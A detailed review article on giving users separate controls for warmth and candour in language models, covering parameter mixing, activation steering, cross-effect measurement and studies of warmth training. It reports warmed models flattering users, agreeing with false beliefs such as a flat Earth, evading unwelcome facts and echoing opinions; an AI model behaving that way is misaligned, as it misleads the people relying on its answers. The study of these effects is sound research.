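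None of the six specialists was trained for candour. The closest, "very informative", concerns background detail rather than unwelcome truths. Most of the test prompts were impersonal questions about topics such as brewing or computer networks. The friendly specialist also learned to be funny, and humour may be unwelcome to someone who has just resigned from a job.

The sample replies to one question, whether a banana is a fruit or a herb, hint that manner can affect content. With expertise and informativeness both set high, the friendly mixture answered that a banana is a fruit but can also count as a herb. This is roughly right, since the plant is a herb and the banana is its fruit. When only the style specialist was changed, the unfriendly mixture wrongly called the banana a herb "rather than a fruit". In another sample, a supposedly unfriendly mixture ended by saying it was happy to help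 with anything else, so the unfriendly specialist had evidently lost much of its influence when merged with two others.

Opposing pairs also offer a way round the single slider. With a warm and a cold specialist, and a candid and an evasive one, a developer could give half of the mixture to each pair:

½[(1 − p) × cold + p × warm] + ½[(1 − q) × evasive + q × candid]

The user could then set p and q separately, although no specialist would contribute more than half. Jang and colleagues varied which specialists they merged but not how much of each they used, so their results don't show how such sliders would work at intermediate settings.

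Specialists are also easy to add later. To add sassy and sarcastic styles, the team trained two more specialists without retraining the others, whereas the combined model had to be retrained on all 16 combinations. With GPT-4 as the judge, the soups won 59% of comparisons with the combined model. A company that already had a warmth specialist could add one for candour without retraining the first.

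### Where mixing breaks down

Soups work best when the rewards are similar, as Rame and colleagues note in an appendix after comparing several pairs of rewards for image captions. For the reward that had least in common with the others, training directly on a weighted sum gave better results than mixing. Soups also did worse in image generation when one of the rewards tended to fall as image quality rose. Rame and colleagues acknowledge that fully opposed rewards would probably give less favourable results, because the specialists end up further apart and M grows.

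Specialised models can conflict. In an experiment on finding objects in photographs, training on small objects made the model worse at finding large ones. An even average of the specialists for small, medium and large objects performed about as well as the starting model. If warmth training and candour training pushed the same parameters in opposite directions, an even mix would likewise cancel much of both, leaving the user with something like the original assistant.

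In *Conditional Language Policy* (2024), Kaiwen Wang, Kidambi and colleagues at Google, including Rame, prove that mixing specialists after training can come close to the best possible result when the specialists' ideal behaviours are compatible. They also construct a case where mixing fails.

Some invented numbers show why compatibility matters. When specialists are close together, averaging their parameters has roughly the same effect as averaging their outputs. In the version that the proof covers, the outputs are log-probabilities, so the probability of each reply in an even mix is proportional to the square root of the product of the specialists' probabilities. Suppose there are only three possible replies about the café:

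| Reply | Broad specialists: warmth / candour | Even mix | Narrow specialists: warmth / candour | Even mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warm and candid | 49% / 49% | 77.6% | 1% / 1% | 4.8% |
| Warm and evasive | 50% / 1% | 11.2% | 98% / 1% | 47.6% |
| Cold and candid | 1% / 50% | 11.2% | 1% / 98% | 47.6% |

A broad warmth specialist spreads its probability across all warm replies, and a broad candour specialist does the same for candid ones, so their mixture favours the reply that is both. Narrow specialists each concentrate on a single reply, and their mixture mostly produces one or the other. Long training on a single reward tends to produce narrow specialists, because it reinforces even tiny advantages in reward. To keep the specialists broad, a developer could train for less time or penalise drift from the starting model more heavily. Adding a third model to the mixture could also help.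 In the captioning experiments, including one trained on the average of both rewards improved the front.

More recent evidence suggests the losses can be moderate. In the comparison by He and colleagues, soups had a hypervolume about 10% worse than separate models on humour and helpfulness, and under 2% worse on harmlessness and helpfulness. This is only indirect evidence about warmth and candour.

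### Training specialists to work together

Conditional Language Policy, the method in Kaiwen Wang's paper, also mixes the specialists' parameters, but it starts doing so during training. At each step, the algorithm draws a random weighting, mixes the parameters in those proportions, and has the mixture write a reply. It then scores the reply with the same weighting and updates the specialists. They therefore learn to do well in combination, whereas an ordinary soup is mixed only after training. To save memory, the specialists can share most of their parameters and differ only in a chosen part.

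On two summarisation datasets, the new method scored higher than soups on both rewards. In one experiment, which rewarded consistency with the source and overlap with a reference summary, a model given the reward weights only in its prompt also beat the soups. But changing those weights moved the results over a narrower range, so the user had less control. Gemini 1.0 Ultra, as a judge, also rated the new method's summaries as better and easier to steer. These results are for summaries, so any claim that joint training would do as much for warmth and candour is an inference.

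The method has a second setting, for how closely the mixture should stay to the starting model. In the earlier formula, a and b can now add up to 1 or less, rather than exactly 1. A user could raise a from 0.3 to 0.6 while keeping b at 0.3. This doubles the warmth specialist's share and leaves the candour specialist's share unchanged, though the candour of the replies might still change.

Several later methods also train for mixing. *Steerable Multi-Objective Group-Relative Preference Optimization with Jointly Trained Low-Rank Adapters* (2026) presents one, and *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) describes others, including one that builds the reward weights into an adapter and one that uses a router to choose among specialised adapters.

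### Making the changes add up

Erdogan (2026), in *Tangent Space Fine-Tuning for Directional Preference Alignment in Large Language Models*, removes the limit on a and b altogether, so the user has two free coefficients. The difficulty is that a model with two changes applied at once may behave in ways that neither change would cause alone. Erdogan's remedy is to train each change on a linear approximation of the model:

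output(S + change) ≈ output(S) + J × change

J contains the rate at which each output changes with each parameter at the starting point. In this approximation, applying two parameter changes together changes the model's raw outputs by exactly the sum of their separate effects. The model calculates the probability of each next token from these raw outputs.

Exact addition does not remove cross-effects. If the warmth change makes replies more evasive on its own, it will still do so when added to the candour change. But its effect on the raw outputs will be the same at every candour setting, which should make the evasiveness easier to compensate for with the candour control.

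Erdogan tested the idea on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small model, with one change for helpfulness and one for verbosity. In one test, the helpfulness coefficient stayed at 1 while the verbosity coefficient rose from 0 to 5. Changes trained in the linear approximation moved the scores smoothly. Ordinary fine-tuning could reach lower verbosity, but it sometimes produced sudden jumps or a collapse in helpfulness. Across nearly the whole front, training in the linear approximation gave more helpful replies at the same or lower verbosity.

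The experiment is small, with replies generated for 100 prompts. The reward model that scored them came from directional preference alignment, and its training data was much like the data used to make the two changes. The experiment gives direct evidence about helpfulness and verbosity in one small model, and a reason to try the same method with warmth and candour.

Erdogan also reports that the helpfulness and verbosity changes were nearly perpendicular in parameter space, and takes this as a sign that they are separate. This is weak evidence, because two random directions in a space with millions of dimensions are almost exactly perpendicular. The changes from ordinary fine-tuning were also nearly perpendicular, yet they interfered with each other at high settings. A developer therefore can't infer from the angle between two changes that a warmth control will leave candour unchanged.

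### What the settings cost to store and serve

*Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026) distinguishes methods that need a training run for every preference, methods that need one for every objective, and methods that train a single model to read the preference. For a model with 7 billion parameters at two bytes each, the approximate costs for two attributes would be:

| | Soup of full copies | Soup of adapters | Control in the prompt |
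|---|---|---|---|
| Training | One run per attribute | One run per attribute | One model for all attributes |
| Adding an attribute | One more run | One more run | Retrain the model |
| Storage | 28 GB | 14 GB plus two small files | 14 GB |
| A new setting | Build another 14 GB model | Rescale the adapters | Write a few tokens |

An adapter of a typical size for LLaMA-7B takes up less than 100 MB, so storage is hardly an obstacle. The mixing does need some care. An adapter stores each change as the product BA of two thin matrices, and averaging the Bs and the As separately gives

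½(B₁ + B₂) × ½(A₁ + A₂) = ¼(B₁A₁ + B₂A₂ + B₁A₂ + B₂A₁)

Averaging the A and B matrices separately gives each specialist's change a quarter of its strength instead of half, and adds B₁A₂ and B₂A₁, which neither specialist learned. Averaging the products B₁A₁ and B₂A₂ avoids both problems.

Serving is the larger expense. A provider usually processes many users' requests in one batch, using one set of parameters. If every user has a different λ and the provider builds a full model for each, the requests can't share a batch. With adapters, the provider can keep one copy of the starting model in memory and add each user's adapter outputs in the right proportions, though this takes some extra computation per token. A control in the prompt avoids both the separate batches and the extra computation, because users with different settings share the same parameters.

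Changing the setting during a conversation also takes less computation when the setting is in the prompt. A server normally stores intermediate results for the messages so far, and a soup with a new λ can't reuse them because they came from different parameters. SteerLM puts its line of scores just before each reply, so the results stored for earlier messages remain valid. A provider would therefore need a good reason to choose soups, such as wanting to add a candour specialist without retraining the model, or finding that users can't change warmth and candour enough with a prompt.

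## How to measure whether two controls are independent

After building warmth and candour controls by any of these methods, a developer still has to check how each control affects the other attribute. This requires moving one control at a time and scoring both attributes.

### A table of effects

The results fit in a small table with a column for each control and a row for each attribute. Each entry is the average change in an attribute when the user moves one control from its lowest setting to its highest and leaves the other where it is. Suppose that a test with scores from 0 to 4 gave these figures:

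| | Warmth control, lowest to highest | Candour control, lowest to highest |
|---|---|---|
| Change in warmth | +1.8 | −0.9 |
| Change in candour | −0.6 | +1.2 |

The entries −0.6 and −0.9 are cross-effects, so neither control is independent in the strict sense. The user can still correct for them by moving both controls. If w and c are the distances moved, as shares of each control's range, and the effects are linear, then

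change in warmth = 1.8w − 0.9c

change in candour = 1.2c − 0.6w

Candour stays the same when c is half of w. Warmth then rises by 1.8w − 0.45w, or 1.35w, so raising it by one point requires w = 0.74 and c = 0.37. Software could make this correction automatically and show the user two sliders that each change only one attribute. These sliders would have a shorter range. Starting from the lowest settings, they could raise warmth by at most 1.35 points and candour by at most 0.9.

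This correction is impractical when the two controls do nearly opposite things, because the user then has, in effect, only one control. Suppose the warmth control changed warmth by +1.8 and candour by −1.0, and the candour control changed warmth by −1.7 and candour by +1.0. To keep candour constant, the user would have to move both controls equally far. Over the full range, warmth would rise by only 0.1, so a rise of one point would take ten times the available range. The result would also be sensitive to small measurement errors. If the −1.7 were really −1.6, the user would need five times the range, and if it were −1.8, no correction would work.

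Real effects may not be linear. In NVIDIA's test of SteerLM, more than half of the rise in toxicity came in the first third of the scale. A cross-effect can also depend on the other control's setting. A reply that already omits every unwelcome fact can't become less candid, so turning up warmth might not affect candour at the lowest candour setting but reduce it by 1.2 points at the highest. The average change would be −0.6 points, the same as if warmth reduced candour by 0.6 points at every setting.

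### Testing the whole grid

A sound test covers every combination of settings. With five settings per control there are 25 combinations, and 200 prompts would give 5,000 replies. Every combination should use the same prompts, because some prompts leave much more to be candid about than others, and a different mix at one setting could look like an effect of the control. If the change in candour from adjusting warmth has a standard deviation of one point across prompts, the average over 200 prompts has a standard error of 0.07. That is precise enough to detect an average change of −0.6 but not to distinguish −0.1 from zero.

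Reply length can distort the test because a warmer reply is usually longer and so has room for more facts. The developer could ask for about the same length at every setting, then check that the replies match it. The limit has to be generous, though, because the sympathetic opening in the café example alone takes 18 words. A limit of 30 would force the model to drop facts to be kind, which would create the cross-effect the test was meant to measure.

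As in the dataset proposed earlier, candour should be scored against a checklist of relevant facts, and warmth should be scored by a separate group of raters. For the café, the checklist might have four items: the rent requires 200 customers a day, the room can serve 96, the plan therefore fails as it stands, and the user should ask about returning to the old job before signing the lease. A reply that states three of these items would get a candour score of 3. Using models as judges would make it affordable to score 5,000 replies, but people should also score a sample from all 25 combinations, since a model's scores may match people's on cold replies but not on warm ones.

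None of the original papers on the three methods includes such a grid for warmth and candour, or the measurements needed to complete one for the attributes they did study. NVIDIA's researchers moved SteerLM's toxicity, verbosity and complexity settings, but reported each setting's effect only on its own attribute. (They also retrained without one label, but that changed the training data rather than the user's setting. The correlations between HelpSteer scores also describe the data.) The main test of directional preference alignment and the language tests of rewarded soups each moved a single slider that trades one reward against another, so they can't show what happens when one control moves and the other stays fixed. Erdogan later raised the verbosity coefficient alone, but that fills in only one column of the grid.

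### Judges who let one score influence another

Even a full grid gives misleading results if the scores are biased. One such bias is the halo effect, which *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024) defines, quoting from psychology, as "the influence of a global evaluation on evaluations of individual attributes". For instance, someone who likes the manner of a reply may also rate its content more highly.

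Suppose the first table gives the true effects, but the judge adds a third of any change in warmth to the candour score. Moving the warmth control from lowest to highest would then seem to change candour by −0.6 + 0.6, or zero. The cross-effect would not appear in the results, and a user who turned warmth all the way up would lose 0.6 points of candour without warning. The opposite bias is also plausible, because some people take bluntness as a sign of honesty. If a judge subtracted a third of the change in warmth, a warmth control with no real effect on candour would seem to lower it by 0.6.

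*A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* tests for the effect by asking a model to rate one attribute of something, with and without a good or bad description of an unrelated attribute. A developer could adapt this by asking for candour scores on pairs of replies that state the same facts, one warmly and one coldly, such as the two candid replies about the café. Any consistent difference between the warm and cold replies' scores is bias, and the developer can correct the table by the average difference.

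Asking a model judge for all the scores at once makes the problem worse. *Large Language Models are Inconsistent and Biased Evaluators* (2024) found that when GPT-4 judged several attributes in the same prompt, earlier scores influenced later ones. Its scores had a correlation of 0.979, compared with 0.315 for human scores. GPT-4 is now an old model, but *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) still has its judges consider one criterion at a time in its main runs, partly to avoid halo effects.

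Separate prompts don't entirely remove the halo effect, because the judge still reads the warm wording while scoring candour. A checklist helps more, since a question like "Does the reply state that the room can serve 96 people?" leaves little room for a general impression to affect the score. People have this bias too. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), an audit of essay scoring, sensibly measures the halo effect in model judges against a baseline from trained human raters.

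### Failures that an average can hide

Suppose 180 of the 200 test prompts are practical questions and 20 come from people in distress. If turning up warmth leaves candour unchanged on the practical questions but lowers it by 2 points on the other 20, the average cross-effect is only −0.2. A developer might reasonably ignore an average that small, even though the control fails badly for the users who most need both qualities.

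There is some direct evidence that the kind of prompt matters. Ibrahim and colleagues found that warmth training increased wrong answers by 7.6 percentage points on ordinary prompts and by 11.0 on prompts that stated a user's belief. The EMO-FACT test in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* also shows that emotional context can change how well a model handles facts. Neither result concerns a control that a user can adjust, but both are good reasons to report results for emotional prompts separately. The cleanest comparison would use two versions of each prompt with the same facts. One version of the café prompt would mention the resignation and the user's fear, and the other would give only the rent, seats and opening hours.

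Averaging scores across attributes can hide a loss in the same way. A control that raised warmth by 2 points and lowered candour by 1 would improve the average of the two.

### Side effects of written requests

Researchers have mostly measured cross-effects for attributes other than warmth and candour, and in models steered by means other than the three training methods. Chang, Schnabel and colleagues (2025), in *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation*, asked models to rewrite texts and measured reading difficulty, formality, variety of vocabulary and length. They used formulas instead of judges, so a halo effect can't explain their results. No comparable formula exists for warmth or candour. The main test paired each of 64 source texts with 32 requests. Each request called for changes in three of the attributes, such as "slightly more formal" or "much longer", and the fourth was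 supposed to stay the same.

They split a model's error into miscalibration and side effects. Miscalibration is how far the model overshoots or undershoots in the requested direction, as a share of the distance requested. Side effects are movement at right angles to the request, divided by the total movement. In the first invented table, the warmth control scores 0.6 / √(1.8² + 0.6²), or 0.32, for side effects, and the candour control scores 0.9 / √(1.2² + 0.9²), or 0.60.

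For Llama-3.3-70B, the median was 0.718, or about 46° away from the requested direction. The invented candour control is about 37° off. This comparison slightly favours the invented control, because the real model has four attributes and so more directions in which side effects can occur. Larger models were better at making changes of the right size, but their side effects were nearly as severe as those of smaller models.

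Some side effects followed associations between attributes. When Chang and colleagues asked for harder text without mentioning formality, the rewrites also became more formal. On their scale, a distance of 1 covers the middle 95% of source texts for one attribute. Llama-3.3-70B had a median total error of 0.404 when requests called for moving difficulty and formality in the same direction, and 0.535 when they called for moving them in opposite directions. The same could happen with warmth and candour if kind messages in the training text tend to leave out bad news, but that is an inference.

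Llama-3.1-8B still had severe side effects when told not to change anything else, under every wording the team tried. Generating several rewrites and keeping the best reduced the error, so the model could produce better ones, but doubling the number of attempts lowered the median error by at most 0.031. A cross-effect can therefore reflect a model's usual output more than the limits of its ability.

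The team then used reinforcement learning to train Llama-3.1-8B on difficulty and formality alone. The average error fell from 0.300 to 0.119. Chang and colleagues also report that the gap in side effects between same-direction and opposite-direction requests shrank from 0.114 to 0.005, and suggest that the two attributes became easier to control independently. Their figures support this only weakly:

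| Side effects | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Both attributes in the same direction | 0.216 | 0.322 |
| Attributes in opposite directions | 0.330 | 0.317 |

The gap closed mainly because side effects became worse on the easier requests. Even so, the trained model is far more useful. Before training, the model copied the source text unchanged for 13% of prompts and made little of the requested change on the rest, and a control can avoid side effects by doing nothing. When the model was rewarded only for avoiding side effects, it avoided nearly all of them (a score of 0.025), but miscalibration rose from 0.986 to 1.463. Developers should therefore report the intended effect next to every cross-effect.

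### Side effects of changing a model's activations

Another way to steer a model is to change its activations, the numbers it calculates as it processes text. In the simplest version, a researcher averages the activations from examples with some quality, does the same for examples without it, and calls the difference w. While the model writes, the researcher replaces each activation h at a chosen layer with h + αw. The researcher can use α as a control at inference time, without retraining the model.

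In *SteeringSafety*, Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025) steered three small models with five methods of this general kind and measured what else changed across 18 datasets. One target was hallucination, which includes making unsupported claims and contradicting a supplied text. They summarised the unintended changes as the square root of the average squared change, so that rises and falls couldn't cancel out. Social behaviours (including sycophancy) and moral and political judgments changed most, by over 10 points on Llama-3.1-8B and about 5 on the other two models. Reasoning changed by less than 2 points.

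Averaging can hide side effects that go in opposite directions. Steering against hallucination moved political answers by as much as 25% to the right in one case and 28% to the left in another, which would average to almost zero.

Siu and colleagues also divided the intended improvement by the unintended change. For hallucination, only two of the 15 combinations of model and method had a ratio above 1, and four had negative ratios because hallucination got worse. The ratios make the methods look better than they are, because the improvement is measured as a share of the remaining room for improvement, while the unintended change is measured in plain points. These results are direct evidence that steering for factual accuracy can disturb social behaviour. However, the study did not measure warmth, and a model can be accurate without being candid.

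The methods that Siu and colleagues tested steer one attribute at a time. *ORBIT* (Ghasemi, Ziashahabi and colleagues, 2026) steers several together. Adding the vectors for separate attributes works poorly, because longer vectors dominate and opposing ones partly cancel. ORBIT instead checks which of the wanted attributes each activation opposes, combines the directions for those attributes, and rotates only the relevant part of the activation towards the combined direction.

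In one test, Ghasemi and colleagues tried to make Llama-3-8B's replies more helpful, more coherent and shorter. GPT-4o scored replies to 500 prompts on HelpSteer's 0-to-4 scales. The table shows the change in scores from the unsteered model for ORBIT and for two methods that learn how to combine attributes, MSRS and MAT-STEER.

| Method | Helpfulness | Coherence | Verbosity |
|---|---|---|---|
| ORBIT | +0.006 | +0.082 | −0.202 |
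| MSRS | −0.204 | −0.204 | +0.008 |
| MAT-STEER | −0.240 | −0.226 | +0.188 |

ORBIT shortened the replies without reducing helpfulness, although the changes are small. MAT-STEER made them longer and less helpful, the opposite of the intended effect. But every method steered for all three targets at once, so the results compare the methods and can't show the separate effect of each target, such as what steering for brevity alone did to helpfulness or coherence.

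Another of their tests used attributes closer to warmth and candour. They steered Llama-3.2-3B towards empathy and sycophancy together, and a model judge scored the replies from 0 to 10. Empathy rose from 6.75 to 8.75 and sycophancy from 1.94 to 3.44. With six simpler ways of combining the same directions, sycophancy stayed between 1.88 and 2.00, although one of them raised empathy to 7.56. That result is mildly encouraging for a user who wants warmth without sycophancy, but it is weak evidence. The averages are all multiples of one sixteenth, so there may have been only 16 replies per method. The judge also scored both attributes in the same prompt, so one score could have influenced the other.

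Steering can worsen qualities that nobody meant to change. When Ghasemi and colleagues made replies more casual and less expert, the casual score rose from 1.50 to 8.19 and the expert score fell from 7.31 to 1.41, but coherence also dropped from 94.7 to 84.4 out of 100. In a separate test of an optional boost that strengthens the steering, coherence averaged 82.2 at the normal boost, 56.6 at twice that level and 30.5 at four times. A user with two nearly opposite controls therefore couldn't expect to gain an extra point of warmth by pushing both far beyond their normal range.

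Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, come closest to filling in a table of effects for qualities related to warmth and candour. They steered three behaviours one at a time, namely agreement with false claims, agreement with true claims, and exaggerated praise of the user, and measured all three each time. The next table gives the results for two of their models in percentage points, averaged over the layers they steered.

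| Model | Behaviour steered | Change in that behaviour | Largest change in another |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | Agreement with false claims | 16.63 | 1.02 |
| Qwen3-30B | Agreement with true claims | 8.67 | 0.40 |
| Qwen3-30B | Praise | 9.34 | 0.42 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Agreement with false claims | 7.09 | 0.55 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Agreement with true claims | 7.55 | 2.20 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Praise | 38.75 | 7.89 |

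The largest cross-effect was between 5% and 29% of the intended change, compared with 33% and 75% in the first invented table. Praise is mostly a matter of manner, and agreement with a false claim is mostly a matter of content, so this is direct evidence that a model can change one with little change in the other. Applying this result to warmth and candour is an inference. The questions were simple sums and facts, such as 18 − 12, that the model could answer correctly when nobody suggested an answer. They didn't test whether it would volunteer an unwelcome truth.

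The baseline may also have hidden some cross-effects. Half of the users' claims were true, and the unsteered Qwen model agreed with nearly all of those and almost none of the false ones. Steering towards praise could therefore hardly have increased agreement with true claims, even if it would do so where baseline agreement was lower.

The separation was weaker in harder tests on Qwen3-30B. On questions about common misconceptions, the intended change was 4.5 times the largest cross-effect for agreement with false claims and 2.9 times for agreement with true ones. In conversations where a user kept pressing a false assumption, steering towards agreement with false claims made the model give in 0.26 turns earlier, compared with 0.02 turns for steering towards agreement with true claims. But they increased the number of times the model reversed its position by 0.14 and 0.10 respectively. Vennemeyer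 and colleagues call the effects of the true-claims direction negligible, which fits the result for when the model gave in much better than the result for reversals.

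## What happens to truthfulness when models are made warmer

The steering experiments changed praise and agreement in models that had not been trained to be kind. Other teams have trained or prompted models to be warmer and then checked whether their answers were still true. None of these teams gave users separate controls for warmth and candour, so any conclusion about such controls is an inference from their results.

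### Five warmer models and their mistakes

Ibrahim and colleagues published their experiment in *Nature* in 2026, and the figures here are from that version, not the 2025 preprint. They made five models warmer: Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-Small, Qwen-2.5-32B, Llama-3.1-70B and GPT-4o. The training conversations came from ShareGPT, with equal numbers from six categories, including factual questions, requests for advice and refusals, so that no model would learn to be warm in only one kind of task.

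The team checked GPT-4o's warm rewrites by comparing 50 of the 3,667 with the original replies. A sample of that size would reveal a common fault, but if one rewrite in 50 had lost a fact, the sample would include none of the faulty rewrites more than a third of the time.

The researchers measured warmth by using GPT-2, an older language model, to estimate how much more likely a reply was after words such as "My friend said" than after "The stranger said". Human raters also found the trained models warmer than the originals.

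The tests used 500 questions each from TriviaQA (general knowledge), TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) and MedQA (medical exam questions). The team reworded the MedQA questions so that the user seemed to be asking about a relative. Another 125 prompts, called Disinfo, tested whether the models would promote conspiracy theories. The models answered in free text, GPT-4o marked the answers, and people checked a sample of the marks.

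Before warmth training, the models got between 4% and 35% of answers wrong, depending on the task. The training raised the error rate by 8.6 percentage points on MedQA, 8.4 on TruthfulQA, 5.4 on Disinfo and 4.9 on TriviaQA. The paper's abstract gives a range of 10 to 30 points, which presumably describes the worst combinations of model and prompt, since the average increase was below 9 points on every task.

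The team then added a sentence or two to each question. The next table shows how many more errors the warm models made than the originals, estimated by regressions that adjust for model and task.

| Added to the question | Extra errors by warm models (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.4 |
| High or low stakes | 7.4 |
| The user's relationship to the model | 6.6 |
| Any emotion | 8.9 |
| Sadness | 11.9 |
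| Admiration for the model or deference to it | 5.2 |
| A false belief | 11.0 |
| A false belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

Sadness made the largest difference of any single context, while anger and happiness made no significant difference. In the paper's illustration, a user says they feel down about everything and think the Earth is flat. The original model corrects the mistake, but the warm model sympathises and agrees that the Earth is flat.

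The 11.0-point rise in errors when users state a false belief overstates the increase in sycophancy. Warm models also made 7.4 points more errors when users stated no belief, and a question that a model gets wrong either way counts in both figures. Only the difference, roughly 4 points, reflects a greater tendency to give in to the user.

Some of the errors look more like evasion than ignorance. In a summary of the study, Ibrahim and colleagues describe asking models whether coughing prevents a heart attack. Most say this is a hoax, but a warm model might begin, "Coughing is an interesting response when someone is experiencing a heart attack", which wouldn't help someone decide whether to call an ambulance.

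### What the cold models rule out

Fine-tuning can damage a model whatever style it teaches, so Ibrahim and colleagues first checked whether general damage, rather than warmth, could explain the extra errors. The warm models did about as well as the originals on MMLU (multiple-choice questions on many subjects) and GSM8K (school mathematics), except that the warm Llama-3.1-8B scored 8.6 points lower on MMLU. The warm models also refused harmful requests about as often as the originals.

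Response length explained little of the effect of warmth training. The warm models wrote shorter answers than the originals, averaging 734 characters against 877, the opposite of the pattern in the café replies. Shorter answers contained slightly more errors, but adjusting for length lowered the estimated effect only from 7.4 to 7.0 points.

For the main comparison, the team trained Qwen-2.5-32B, Llama-3.1-70B and GPT-4o on the same conversations, with the replies rewritten in the cold style described at the start. These models' error rates ranged from 3 points above those of the original models to 13 points below. The cold models made fewer errors than the warm ones throughout, and the difference was statistically significant in 79% of the conditions. Ibrahim and colleagues had reported about 90% in the preprint, but for only two models, which did not include GPT-4o.

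This rules out the explanation that any training on these conversations would have caused the errors. The evidence is clearest for Qwen and Llama, because their warm and cold versions had identical training settings. The cold version of GPT-4o needed a lower learning rate because its training was unstable. A lower rate changes a model less, which may partly explain why the cold GPT-4o stayed close to the original.

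The comparison doesn't show which feature of the warm replies caused the harm. The warm rewrites were informal and reassuring and validated the user's feelings, while the cold ones went straight to the answer. Training on direct answers may itself improve accuracy, which could have offset some general damage from fine-tuning and made the cold models look unharmed. A third version, trained on the original, unrewritten replies, would help to separate these effects.

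### The same conversations without the warmth

*Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* (the October 2026 paper that introduced the EMO-FACT test) includes that third version. The team rebuilt the ShareGPT training set with 15,870 conversations, about ten times as many as before. They then trained two versions of each of three 8-billion-parameter models, one on the original replies and one on warm rewrites. The table shows how each version changed from the starting model on the sources that Ibrahim and colleagues also used and on a test of empathy in counselling. Here, MASK, the source of the Disinfo prompts, measures whether a model under pressure contradicts what it otherwise treats as true.

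| Test | Llama-3.1: plain / warm | Qwen3: plain / warm | DeepSeek-R1: plain / warm |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA (points) | −9 / −9 | −9 / −6 | −3 / −2 |
| TriviaQA (points) | −2 / −6 | −5 / −9 | −14 / −5 |
| MedQA (points) | −2 / −3 | −3 / −4 | −10 / −9 |
| MASK honesty (points) | −16 / −8 | +32 / +34 | −26 / −11 |
| Empathy (scale of 1 to 5) | −0.22 / +0.81 | −0.91 / +0.05 | −0.36 / +0.94 |

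Plain training lowered scores on factual tests about as much as warm training did. Averaged over the three models, the warm versions scored 1.3 points higher than the plain ones on TruthfulQA, 0.3 higher on TriviaQA and 0.3 lower on MedQA. They also scored about 1.1 points higher for empathy, so the rewriting did make them warmer. The paper attributes most of the damage to a mismatch between conversational training data and factual tests.

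That conclusion is hard to reconcile with the results for the cold models. If ShareGPT conversations damage a model regardless of tone, training on cold versions of them should have damaged it too. The amount of training may explain the discrepancy. Ibrahim and colleagues trained on 1,617 conversations twice, while the newer study used nearly 16,000 once, at twice the learning rate. This heavier training may have caused general damage large enough to hide a modest effect of warmth.

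The format of the tests may matter even more. In the newer study, the models answered TruthfulQA and MedQA by picking an option, so a warm manner had little room to change the answer. Ibrahim and colleagues' warm models also did well on multiple-choice questions and made their extra errors in free text, where a model can sympathise, hedge or change the subject. A user asking about a lease gets free text, so the *Nature* results are probably the better guide for that user, although the newer study gives good reason not to attribute every point of accuracy lost in fine-tuning to warmth.

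### Asking for warmth in a prompt

The same paper tested eight system prompts on GPT-4o-mini and Llama-3.1-8B. The baseline prompt asked for direct answers without emotional language. "Global warmth", taken from Ibrahim and colleagues' instructions, told the model to write as the user's "closest and most supportive friend" whatever the question. "Selective empathy" allowed a sentence or two of sympathy on personal topics and asked for direct answers on factual ones. "Accuracy first" permitted warmth as long as it never led the model to hedge a correct answer or agree with a wrong claim.

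| Model and prompt | GSM8K | TriviaQA | Medical reasoning | Empathy (1 to 5) | Sycophancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, baseline | 0.915 | 0.732 | 0.609 | 3.67 | 93.1% |
| GPT-4o-mini, global warmth | 0.846 | 0.620 | 0.633 | 4.34 | 92.4% |
| GPT-4o-mini, selective empathy | 0.904 | 0.746 | 0.619 | 3.35 | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o-mini, accuracy first | 0.886 | 0.730 | 0.614 | 3.79 | 89.0% |
| Llama, baseline | 0.390 | 0.664 | 0.434 | 3.47 | 96.3% |
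| Llama, global warmth | 0.646 | 0.692 | 0.217 | 4.67 | 95.0% |
| Llama, selective empathy | 0.356 | 0.696 | 0.460 | 3.64 | 89.0% |
| Llama, accuracy first | 0.453 | 0.680 | 0.467 | 3.78 | 77.2% |

Global warmth lowered GPT-4o-mini's scores in mathematics and general knowledge but barely affected its medical reasoning, whereas it raised Llama's mathematics score by two thirds and halved its medical score. The paper suggests that a long, detailed prompt helped Llama, the weaker model, to organise its working, in which case the gain had little to do with warmth. Part of GPT-4o-mini's loss on TriviaQA may also be an artefact, because exact-match scoring could count a chatty paraphrase of the right answer as wrong.

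The selective empathy prompt kept GPT-4o-mini's mathematics score within 0.011 of the baseline, but the model scored lower on empathy than it did under a prompt that banned emotional language. It apparently applied the selective empathy prompt's warning against "unnecessary warmth" even when answering counselling questions. The accuracy first prompt did better on balance. It raised empathy a little for both models, and honesty on MASK rose from 0.120 to 0.664 for GPT-4o-mini and from 0.504 to 0.848 for Llama.

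The sycophancy column is weaker evidence about warmth than it appears. Each question came with a profile of a user who held an opinion on philosophy, politics or language research, and the model's choice of answer counted as sycophantic if it matched that opinion. The models did this over 93% of the time under the baseline prompt, so warmth could hardly raise the rate. Many of the questions also have no settled answer, and siding with a user on a disputed point in philosophy differs from telling them that a failing plan is sound. The results do show that these prompts were poor at stopping models from echoing opinions, since the lowest rates were still 89.0% and 77.2%.

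### Matching the tone to the task

The researchers next tried to train the models to choose a suitable tone. They collected 4,803 examples from sources close to the test topics and had GPT-4o write two sets of replies. In one, every reply was warm. In the other, the tone was direct for mathematics, logic and legal questions, firm for mistaken users, professional for medical and safety questions, and warm for people seeking emotional support.

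| Model | Sycophancy: before / all warm / matched tone | MASK honesty: before / all warm / matched tone |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 | 96.3% / 96.3% / 90.4% | 50% / 27% / 42% |
| Qwen3 | 93.6% / 93.6% / 92.1% | 31% / 22% / 51% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 95.7% / 94.4% / 94.4% | 68% / 55% / 62% |

Matched tone reduced sycophancy by at most about 6 points, and all three models still echoed the user's opinion more than 90% of the time. Warm training did not increase sycophancy on this measure, but scores again had little room to rise.

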